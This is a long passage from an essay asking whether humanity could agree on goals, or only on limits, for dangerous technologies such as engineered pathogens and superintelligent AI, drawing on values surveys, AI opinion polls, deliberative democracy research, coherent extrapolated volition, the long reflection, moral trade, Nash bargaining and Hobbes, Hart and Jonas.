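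The two studies are compatible, because countries can rank broad values in the same order while moving apart on particular questions. Jackson and Medvedev caution that other questions might give a different result and that the samples may miss groups such as indigenous peoples. They also found that the divergence between countries has slowed, and that disagreement within countries shows no general trend.

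The seven questions with the sharpest divergence were about homosexuality, euthanasia, obedience, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. This weakens the case for Joy's hope that humanity might agree on where it is headed. It matters less for limits on technology, since Australia and Pakistan can have different divorce laws and still ban the same pathogen. Differences in values may still make such a ban harder to negotiate. Jackson and Medvedev note that Russia has presented its war in Ukraine as a war against Western values.

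In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), visitors to a website decided which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. More than two million people in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million decisions. Their strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an older one's.

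The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters, which Awad and colleagues called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, favoured the young much less strongly. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence, favoured humans over pets less strongly. The researchers formed the clusters from standardised scores, which compare the strength of countries' preferences, so two clusters can differ even when both prefer the same thing.

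The players were volunteers with internet access and an interest in driverless cars, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. They also knew who would die, whereas people arguing about a pathogen laboratory disagree about whether anyone will. A widely shared preference also does not automatically make good policy. A German ethics commission had already ruled that driverless cars must not choose between people by age, which conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the experiment.

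### What people hope for

In 2020 the United Nations marked its 75th anniversary by asking people about their hopes and fears. The UN's *Shaping Our Future Together* reports that more than 1.5 million people in 195 countries took part. According to IISD, a research institute for sustainable development, the organisers found respondents "remarkably unified". Most people everywhere wanted better access to health care, safe water and education during the pandemic, and the most common worry about the future was climate change and the destruction of nature. Respondents were less united in their forecasts, with 49 per cent expecting people to be better off in 2045 and 32 per cent worse off, according to Devex, a news site about international development.

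The UN's 2020 consultation is probably the closest anyone has come to asking humanity what it wants. It included representative polling of 50,000 people in 50 countries, so its results don't come only from people who chose to take part (UN, 2020). But the public survey took one minute (The Global Observatory, 2020), which is too short to find out whether people who want clean water would also pay for others to have it.

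### What people think about AI

International surveys of AI find wide support for some kind of control but large differences in how people feel about the technology. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, a word that covers everything from a warning label to a ban. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent were equally both. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

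Most of the people surveyed about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, have been Americans. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 adults, described "superhuman AI", mentioned its possible benefits and its critics' warnings, and asked how companies should develop it, if at all. Thirty per cent said nobody should ever develop it, and 34 per cent would allow it once somebody had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Together they make up the much-quoted 64 per cent who wanted it held back. Another 16 per cent favoured normal business development or something faster, and 16 per cent gave ambiguous answers.

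For now, the 30 per cent and the 34 per cent both support holding back on superintelligence. If engineers proved it safe, the 34 per cent would have no reason to object, and support could fall by more than half. The majority is therefore fragile in much the same way as the vote by Groups A and B, although here the two groups' reasons do not contradict each other.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released the poll alongside its 2025 statement against superintelligence. Its president, Max Tegmark, summed up the result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 per cent of respondents chose development as quickly as possible, but the other 95 per cent include everyone who was unsure and about 11 per cent who would leave the matter to normal business.

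Bryson Gillette asked again in September 2026, this time polling 1,000 registered voters. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The difference between the earlier 64 per cent and this 58 per cent doesn't show that opposition fell, because both the question and the population surveyed had changed. Someone who would allow superintelligence only after a proof of safety could reasonably have answered the new question either way.

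Public opinion about regulating AI may be steadier than opinion about AI itself. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44 per cent among Democrats and risen to 56 per cent among Republicans. Yet majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation, including 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans.

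### When the question includes a price

Two people can both tell a pollster that superintelligence should wait until it is safe, even if one would accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other no more than one in a million. They will discover their disagreement when somebody estimates the risk at a level between the two. The word "safe" leaves a trade-off unstated, as do "human control" and "responsible innovation".

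Some pollsters have asked about the trade-off directly. Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found 86 per cent in favour of independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But when the pollsters offered several speeds, only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found the same preference for slowing over stopping that month.

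Delay is fairly easy to accept because most people do not know what they would be waiting for. It would be harder to accept if the question named a consequence, such as a disease staying incurable for another ten years or a rival country taking the lead. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on a poll that came closer to asking this. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. However, respondents rated each aim separately, so they could call all of them important without choosing among them.

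*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a series of forced-choice questions that the AI Policy Institute put to 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026.

| Choice | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

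Standards beat both a ban and no rules, and a ban beats no rules, so the majorities form no cycle. This resembles the version of the earlier example in which licensing won. The wording may have helped standards, since the institute campaigns for AI regulation and described them as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control.

In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This requirement is a safety standard, which most voters like, if a company can meet it, but it amounts to the ban that only 21 per cent chose if no company can. The survey cannot show whether people would still support the requirement if no company could meet it, which is the case that matters most to anyone considering relinquishment.

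Support for banning a local data centre also depended on the alternative. When the data centre would otherwise operate under no special AI rules, 57 per cent wanted to ban it. Support for the same ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. So the 57 per cent figure reflected dislike of a data centre without special rules at least as much as support for a ban.

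### What a weekend of discussion changes

Surveys record what people think before they have heard the other side. Discussion might bring them closer in several ways. In the courtyard dispute, a driver who listens to the parents might change his mind and want a playground. He might still want a car park but come to see the dispute as they do, as a question of how much of the yard cars should take up. Or he might still want a car park but accept a vote that goes against him.

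The best evidence on how people see a dispute comes from deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators, question experts from opposing sides, and then answer the interview questions again.

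List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used nine of these polls, which covered 13 issues. They wanted to know whether discussion brings preferences closer to being single-peaked, the pattern that rules out majority cycles. Their measure is

*S* = *m* / *n*

where *n* is the number of participants and *m* is the largest number whose rankings all fit some single ordering of the options. They measured agreement separately, by squaring the share of participants who put each option first and adding up the squares. The result is the chance that two participants drawn at random (allowing the same person twice) have the same favourite.

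The ban, licence and open groups show that *S* can rise while agreement stays the same. The original rankings of the first two groups fit the line from strict to loose, but the open group's ranking does not, so *S* is 2/3. When the open group moves licensing from last place to second, *S* rises to 1. Agreement stays at 1/3 because nobody has a new favourite.

The polls showed a similar pattern. Averaged over the 13 issues, *S* rose by 0.10, while agreement on a favourite rose for only four issues and fell slightly on average. The option that could beat every other changed on eight issues, so many people had changed their minds, but their views had not generally moved closer together. List and colleagues also found that *S* rose by 0.15 among the participants who knew most at the end and by 0.05 among those who knew least. This suggests that learning contributed to the rise and that people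 were not merely copying a party's ranking.

The effect depended heavily on how familiar the issue was.

| Prior public attention | Issues | Average *S* before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Electricity policies in Texas; tax sharing around New Haven | 0.49 | +0.14 |
| Moderate | Goals for electricity supply in Texas | 0.31 | +0.12 |
| High | Australian republic; British monarchy; New Haven airport | 0.75 | −0.01 |

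The starting points differ partly because the issues had different numbers of options. With three strict choices, *S* cannot fall below 2/3, but with five it can fall to 2/15. List and colleagues adjusted for this and found the same pattern of changes.

Six of the nine polls were for Texas electricity companies, and all nine took place in rich, English-speaking democracies. The organisers also chose the options, so they had already done much of the framing. The results suggest that a well-run weekend of discussion could help people see what they are arguing about when the danger is little known, such as a new technique in virology. For AI, which is constantly in the news, the poll on the British monarchy may be a better guide. Even on the three prominent issues, though, *S* rose by 0.08 among the participants who ended up knowing most, while it fell by 0.11 among those who ended up knowing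 least.

### Group statements written by AI

A weekend with experts and moderators is expensive, so researchers at Google DeepMind tried AI as a cheaper mediator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) put British participants into small groups and had each person write an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

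Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Their own opinions also moved closer together, with agreement within groups rising by about eight percentage points. This is evidence that some people changed their minds. List and colleagues did not generally find that such changes produced agreement. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so the comparison does not show whether the AI would do better than trained mediators.

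It is also easier to endorse a statement than to agree on a policy. A drafter who wants everyone's approval has good reason to choose words like "appropriate safeguards", which the ban group and the open group could both accept. A mediated statement on pathogens would be more informative if its drafter had to name the experiments that laboratories must give up.

In 2025 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI on a larger scale to sort the ideas of nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, about their town's future. The residents proposed about 4,000 ideas, and more than half of them won the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. However, the residents did not have to fit the ideas into a budget, and a council that tried to carry them all out would have to choose among them.

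### Assemblies of the whole world

A few people have tried to assemble a small group that represents humanity. The Global Assembly of 2021 brought 100 people together online to discuss the climate crisis. Its organisers chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, local groups recruited candidates near each place, and a second lottery picked the members. The members wrote a declaration, which the organisers presented at that year's United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. The assembly showed that people with very different schooling and languages can write a common text. Governments had not promised to act on it, so the members never had to impose a burden on anyone.

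In *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar body for a technology much closer to Joy's concerns. They wanted at least 100 ordinary people from around the world, with no stake in the field, to consider principles for editing the genes of humans, animals and plants. The pandemic delayed the worldwide meeting, but national juries went ahead, including one in Australia in 2021. In Britain in 2022, most members of a jury of 21 voted to ask the government to consider changing the law so that doctors could edit embryos to prevent serious genetic conditions. All the jurors had personal experience of such a condition, so they knew what was at stake better than most people do, but a jury drawn from the general public might have voted differently.

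An assembly of 100 people can't reveal much about the views of eight billion, because a country with 1 per cent of the world's population would have about one member. It is better suited to finding out whether strangers from very different societies can understand one another's reasons. It doesn't show whether people who didn't take part would accept the members' conclusions.

### Accepting a decision one opposes

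Deliberative polls and mediated statements rarely test whether people will accept a binding decision they dislike, since the participants usually decide nothing that binds them. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which a fair procedure made people more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the result mattered far more. Many of the decisions were hypothetical, so the losers had little at stake. People facing a real ban on their work or medicine would probably mind the result more.

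People often accept unwelcome results when the procedure is well established. In 1999 Australians voted on replacing the Queen with a president whom parliament would appoint. Many republicans wanted to elect the president directly and voted against the proposal, which lost with about 45 per cent of the vote. Republicans have since campaigned for another referendum instead of disputing that one. They already accepted the constitution and could hope to win next time. That hope would mean little to a minority who thought the winning side's technology might kill everyone.

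No procedure for the whole world has that kind of standing, and people differ over who should run one. Americans in the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey most often chose international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, followed by national regulators. But the respondents who knew least about AI's current abilities most often chose technology companies. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China, the two countries that produce much of the most advanced AI.

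## Whether people would agree after long reflection, or could strike a bargain

Surveys show what people think after a minute, and citizens' assemblies show what they think after a weekend. Someone who shares Joy's hope could reply that people would agree if they knew much more and thought for much longer. One proposal is to have a machine work out what people would want under those conditions, and another is for humanity to spend centuries finding out for itself.

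### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal engineers should give a superintelligent AI if they learned how to give it one. He did not trust programmers to write down the right moral principles, because later generations might find those principles barbaric. He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that.

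The AI would start from the minds of everybody alive, which it would model in detail. A simple case shows what it would do next. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky extends this to what people would wish if they:

- "knew more", as Fred would if he saw inside the boxes;
- "thought faster", and so noticed better ways of getting what they want;
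- "were more the people we wished we were", so that a man who wants to kill out of hatred, but hopes to outgrow hatred, would no longer want to kill;
- "had grown up farther together", influencing one another instead of each reflecting alone.

Where the resulting wishes conflict, the AI would consider how strong and clear they are, as well as how many people share them. A strong and clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity could cancel a weak and confused one among 60 per cent. The AI would also need less consensus to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's far wiser selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good one to stop anybody from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory to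 work out, the AI would stop or consult its programmers.

Before he published these rules, Yudkowsky began to worry that a procedure with compromise built into it could hardly ever get rid of compromise, so he wanted the first procedure to be able to replace itself with whatever humanity would prefer. But somebody still has to write the first procedure, and he admits that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." That person would have to decide, for instance, how to weigh strength of feeling against numbers of people, which is the same problem as choosing the weights in Harsanyi's sum.

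The proposal does not assume that people would converge. If they did not, the AI would have little to act on, except perhaps some things to prevent.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would have people do the thinking themselves. In his book *The Precipice*, quoted in *What is existential security*, Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. People first reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, to a low level and keep it there. They then hold a "long reflection" on what is worth pursuing, and only afterwards pursue it. The economist Hanson (2021) notes in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that Ord has written of a reflection lasting "centuries (or more)" and MacAskill of one lasting perhaps a million years.

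The first phase is very demanding. Ord calculates that at a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be just over 90 per cent.

During the reflection, people would put off irreversible projects such as settling other star systems. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* objects that restricting physical progress for so long could also damage people's ability to reason and to improve morally. MacAskill himself has become less attached to the idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he treats the long reflection as one option among several. He now recommends aiming for conditions that would help people achieve whatever they later decide they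 want, such as very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and a wide choice of futures.

### Whether informed people would converge

Philosophers disagree about whether long reflection would lead people to agree. Derek Parfit, the most hopeful, predicted in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, shared the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He attributed many disagreements to factual mistakes or self-interest, and others to both sides wrongly assuming that a question has a precise answer. He also argued that the best versions of three rival theories (Kant's ethics, contractualism and a form of consequentialism) support the same principles, and he compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he had pointed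 out that very few people had ever worked on non-religious ethics full time, so it was too early to give up on agreement.

Michael Smith reached a similar view by asking what it means to have a reason. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people have a reason to do something if fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do it. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, knows all the relevant facts and has desires that fit together. Smith says that when people argue about what there is reason to do, they assume that everyone who reasoned well enough would reach the same answer, and that people have sometimes reached one, as with the wrongness of slavery. But this mainly shows that people argue *as if* they would converge. Smith accepted that if rational people would not converge, there would be no reasons of the kind he was describing.

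Sharon Street thinks they need not converge. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she discusses an "ideally coherent Caligula", who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has all the facts and no conflicting desires, so better information and clearer thinking would only make him a more efficient torturer. Street concludes that he has reason to torture people, because what anyone has reason to do depends on the values they start with. (Everyone else has excellent reason to stop him.)

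Caligula shows that rationality does not guarantee agreement, but he is weak evidence about how far real people would disagree, because real people share an evolutionary history and much of their upbringing. An ordinary disagreement is more worrying for Joy. Two people who are neither cruel nor confused could know everything about a line of pathogen research and still disagree about how many children's lives they would give up to make extinction slightly less likely.

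David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned instead whether a fully informed version of a person would be a good judge for the actual person. Sobel argued in 1994 that such a judge must know from the inside what different lives are like, and that some lives depend on ignorance. Someone who remembers a hundred other lives cannot know what it is like to be an Amish woman who has never learned what else her society offers. Sobel also worried that a vastly improved self might see an ordinary life as people now see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it was not worth living. Rosati argued in 1995 that learning so much would change someone's personality, in effect creating another person, and that it is unclear why this new person's wishes should have authority over the original person's life.

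Smith partly answers this by asking what the rational self would want the actual self to do, not what the rational self would do. A calm squash player would shake hands after a defeat, but if he knew his actual self was furious enough to hit the winner, he would advise him to leave the court. This allows for the difference between the two selves, but it doesn't explain why the rational self's values should count when the actual person rejects them.

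Ignoring that rejection would be dangerous in politics. Yudkowsky warns against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. He writes that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests.

### What agreement would prove

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill work out what each side should expect.

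If moral realism is true, good arguments might lead very different people towards the same moral beliefs. But the moral truth might be so strange that people would not want to act on it. If moral beliefs always motivate those who hold them, people might avoid learning that truth. Otherwise, they might learn it and carry on as before, like someone who accepts that she ought to give more to charity but does not.

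If moral anti-realism is true, the demands of morality are closer to what people already want, but nothing makes different people's views converge. Their conclusions will depend on where they start and how they choose to reflect. Even two people who both ended up wanting as much happiness as possible could disagree about which kinds of experience were best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who set out from the same spot are still close after ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. In the simplest version of this model, the average distance between them grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for a hundred times as long leaves them ten times as far apart. Many realists would dispute the model's assumption that nothing draws them towards the same place.

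Convergence would not show that realism is true. Nearly everyone likes sweet food because of how humans evolved, and this isn't evidence that sweetness is good in itself. Pressure can also produce agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long conflict with the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that convergence on a belief supports its truth only when the belief's truth best explains the convergence. Continued disagreement would not refute realism either, since some people might be wrong.

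Joy does not need to settle this, because his condition would be met even if everyone came to share the same goals for no better reason than a shared liking for sugar.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how humanity could reach a future close to the best possible. That would require most people with power to find the correct moral view and want to act on it, which Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future* calls "pretty unlikely". MacAskill puts the expected value of the future at about 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, assuming that humanity survives and including the chance that people with different values will make deals.

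The agreement they question is much narrower than any needed to govern a technology. They accept that people with very different outlooks already agree about health, wealth and freedom, because these are useful for almost any purpose. They expect that agreement to break down once technology lets each group pursue its ultimate goals directly. Their argument counts against Joy's hope that humanity might agree on where it is headed and why, but it does not show that people would disagree about preventing engineered plagues.

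### Trading instead of agreeing

People whose moral views never converge can still make deals. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as trade that differences in moral views make possible. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and her friend Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause the other cares about more, and both think the world is better for it.

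Even direct opponents can sometimes trade. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control, their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they could agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each would then value the original gifts as a net $500 for their own side, so they should trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

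Trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway. A contract with penalties can help keep Paul to his diet, but it can't show what he would have done without the deal. In 2012 the website Repledge tried to match opposing American political donations and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

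Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is more likely than universal agreement to lead to a very good future. Trade works best when groups want different things. If most people wanted a pleasant human civilisation and a minority wanted to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have the other galaxies. A single project can also serve two values. For example, an orchard with swings might satisfy both the gardeners and the parents in the courtyard.

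Deals are much harder when groups want the same resources without limit, or want to use them in incompatible ways. A worshipper of one god may find it easier to trade with an environmentalist than with a worshipper of another god. Trade also fails to protect a moral view if nobody with power holds it, or if a majority bans what a minority values most. The two authors worry most about threats, because a group could extract concessions by threatening to do something that another group finds terrible.

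### What each side gets if talks fail

Ord does not try to say which of several possible deals people would choose. The mathematician John Nash had proposed an answer in 1950. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be what two sides get if talks fail, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be what they get from a deal. Among the deals that leave neither side worse off than failure would, Nash's solution is the one that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

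Nash's bargaining rule picks the deal that maximizes one side's gain multiplied by the other's. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It leaves no way to help one side without hurting the other, and it treats identically placed sides alike. Its choice stays the same if one side scores its outcomes on a different scale, or if a deal the sides would not have chosen becomes unavailable. Because of the condition about scales, the two sides can use the rule without comparing their satisfaction, which Harsanyi's sum requires them to do.

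Suppose a hopeful bloc plans pathogen research that it values at $4 billion, and a worried bloc considers the danger as bad as losing $12 billion. They discuss a deal in which the worried bloc pays the hopeful bloc *p* billion dollars to cancel the research. Assume that each side's satisfaction rises linearly with money.

If talks fail, the worried bloc gets −12 and the hopeful bloc gets 4. With a deal, they get −*p* and *p*. The solution maximises the product of their gains, (12 − *p*) × (*p* − 4). A payment of 6 gives 6 × 2 = 12, a payment of 8 gives 4 × 4 = 16, and a payment of 10 gives 2 × 6 = 12. The solution is therefore 8, which leaves each bloc $4 billion better off than without a deal. The research stops even though the blocs still disagree about whether it is reckless or worthwhile.

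The payment depends heavily on what would happen without a deal.

| If talks fail | Worried bloc gets | Hopeful bloc gets | Payment to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research goes ahead | −12 | 4 | 8 |
| It goes ahead, but a vaccine halves the harm | −6 | 4 | 5 |
| The hopeful bloc does more dangerous research | −20 | 2 | 11 |
| An existing ban stays in force | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The research stops in all four cases, but the payment ranges from nothing to $11 billion. With a ban already in force, the hopeful bloc would have to buy permission to do the research, but it would offer at most $4 billion and the worried bloc would accept no less than $12 billion. So whoever sets the default largely determines who pays. If the vaccine cut the harm to $3 billion, no deal could stop the research, because the worried bloc would pay at most $3 billion and the hopeful bloc would want at least $4 billion.

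The hopeful bloc values the more dangerous research less, yet a credible plan to do it raises the payment from $8 billion to $11 billion. Ord gives a milder example, in which someone who doesn't care about animals starts eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. He expects people to stop offering such payments if the offers do more harm than good. That seems plausible for vegetarians, but a bloc that fears a plague may not dare to stop paying.

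It also matters when people bargain. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that contains Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, points out that many people today would be satisfied with fairly modest goods. Once they were very rich, they might want ever more resources for themselves, and it would then be harder to satisfy them under the same bargaining rule. Bargaining also favours whoever would lose least by walking away, and it gives nothing to future generations, who can't take part.

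### Whether holding back has to come first

Ord puts safety before reflection for an obvious reason, since a dead species cannot reflect. But this causes trouble for anyone who wants to use the long reflection to rescue Joy's argument:

1. Humanity must agree on its goals before it can know what to relinquish.
2. It will agree on its goals only after a long reflection.
3. It can reflect for that long only if it has already held back the most dangerous technologies.

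If all three are true, humanity has to relinquish these technologies before it can know which ones to relinquish. The problem is even plainer for coherent extrapolated volition, which needs a superintelligent AI and so cannot help people decide whether to build one.

Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* makes a related objection to Ord's plan. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and creating either is the kind of momentous decision that the reflection is supposed to come before. The entry *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, adds that reducing risk often means giving up options, so it may be impossible to separate the phase of reducing risk from the phase of reflection.

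The natural reply is to reject the first claim and hold that humanity needs to agree only on a procedure to begin with, and can leave its goals for later. MacAskill compares this to people lost in the wilderness, who can agree to climb to higher ground before they know where they are going. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such an agreement may be easier to reach early, because nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection, so nobody can be sure whom a given procedure will favour.

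This does avoid the circularity, but people are less ignorant than the reply assumes. A religious believer may be confident that honest reflection will confirm her faith, and will distrust any procedure that seems to lead away from it. Someone with a fatal disease knows that a century of restraint will mean his death, whatever humanity concludes at the end.

People would also need a rule for deciding when to end the reflection. If a bare majority could end it, it might last only until the next election. Hanson fears that if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group that had grown used to a static world could keep it going forever.

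The more basic difficulty is that agreement on a procedure is enough only if the procedure happens to lead to restraint. People who accept a procedure must accept its result, even if the result is to go ahead. In the earlier example with the ban, licence and open groups, open development beats a ban in a fair vote. Everyone could respect that result, and the dangerous technology would go ahead before the reflection had begun.

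A bargain like the one between the two blocs could also stop the research, if the worried side can compensate the other and somebody can enforce the deal. Otherwise, people would have to agree to restrain the research, at least for now. The believer and the atheist could both accept such limits without expecting to reach the same conclusions after long reflection.

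## The case for agreeing only on what to avoid

A believer and an atheist who support banning the same research agree on limits. Since the seventeenth century, some philosophers have held that a divided population can expect little more agreement than this but can still live under common laws.

### Evils that people share

Thomas Hobbes wrote during the English civil wars, when people were killing one another partly over how to worship God. In the chapter *Of the Difference of Manners*, he denies that there is any "greatest good" of the kind older moralists described. He thinks happiness is a continual movement from one desire to the next, and that people's desires differ.

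People's fears differ less than their goals. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of others, so nobody is safe without a power that rules over everyone. He says people are inclined to peace by fear of death, the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one, and can use reason to find terms they agree on. Joy's worry that one person with a grudge might kill millions applies Hobbes's argument on a larger scale.

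But shared fear does not guarantee restraint. Hobbes also saw that someone who distrusts his neighbours has good reason to attack first, even if he would be content with what he has. He wrote that kings face each other like gladiators with weapons drawn. He thought this did far less harm than fighting between individuals, because each king's arms protected his own subjects' work. That reasoning does not apply to a plague that would kill the subjects of every king.

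The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart also started from survival, as Hobbes did, but relied on much less psychology. In "Laws and Morals", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart recalls that Aristotle included the cultivation of the intellect in the proper end of human life and that Aquinas included the knowledge of God, both of which people have disputed. Hobbes and David Hume settled for survival. Hart treats the wish to survive as a plain fact about most people, one that could have been otherwise. But he argues that anyone who asks how people should live together, rather than how to run a "suicide club", already assumes that they intend to live.

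Hart argues that because people can easily hurt one another, their basic rules are mostly prohibitions, above all on violence. These rules leave everyone free to decide what to live for. Enough people must follow the rules willingly before they can make others follow them.

Hobbes and Hart are both talking about people's wish to stay alive themselves. An eighty-year-old may have that wish very strongly and still lose nothing if humanity dies out in 2150. The same wish can even be a reason to support a dangerous technology. In his essay for the Extropy Institute, More calls ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity" and wants faster research to end it.

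In his 1979 book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that technology had changed in kind because its effects were now worldwide, cumulative and irreversible. The first duty was therefore to make sure that there would still be people able to take responsibility for anything (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). Jonas did not base this duty on what anyone wanted. If our descendants did not mind losing their human dignity, he wrote, their failure to protest would be "the gravest accusation" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books).

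Jonas also wrote, "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." People often discover what they value by imagining its loss, so he advised moral philosophers to consult fears before wishes, an approach he called the heuristics of fear. Because so much is at stake, he would also give forecasts of bad outcomes priority over forecasts of good ones.

The claim is plausible for familiar dangers. The twelve households could agree about petrol in an afternoon even if they argued about the garden for years. It is less convincing for a technology that has not yet hurt anyone. The sceptical and worried forecasters all had reason to want to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagreed about whether AI would cause one. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* that Jonas told people they *ought* to fear for future generations. This suggests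 that they did not already do so.

Jonas's own reason for his limit is not common ground either. He held that being is absolutely better than non-being, and that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself. Many people who would sign a treaty against engineered plagues would reject these claims or have no opinion about them. His limit could win wide support only if people could accept it for other reasons.

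### One rule, several reasons

The best-known example of such an agreement is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In November 1947, during the drafting, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain spoke in Mexico City to UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. In the speech, a chapter in the Jacques Maritain Center's *The Range of Reason*, he said that people's minds had never been so deeply divided, but that they could still share "common practical notions". A Christian and a rationalist may both support a democratic charter, although each thinks the other's justification for it is false. The Catholic Herald reports that Maritain later recalled people with opposed ideologies who had drafted a list of rights and said they agreed on it "providing we are not asked why".

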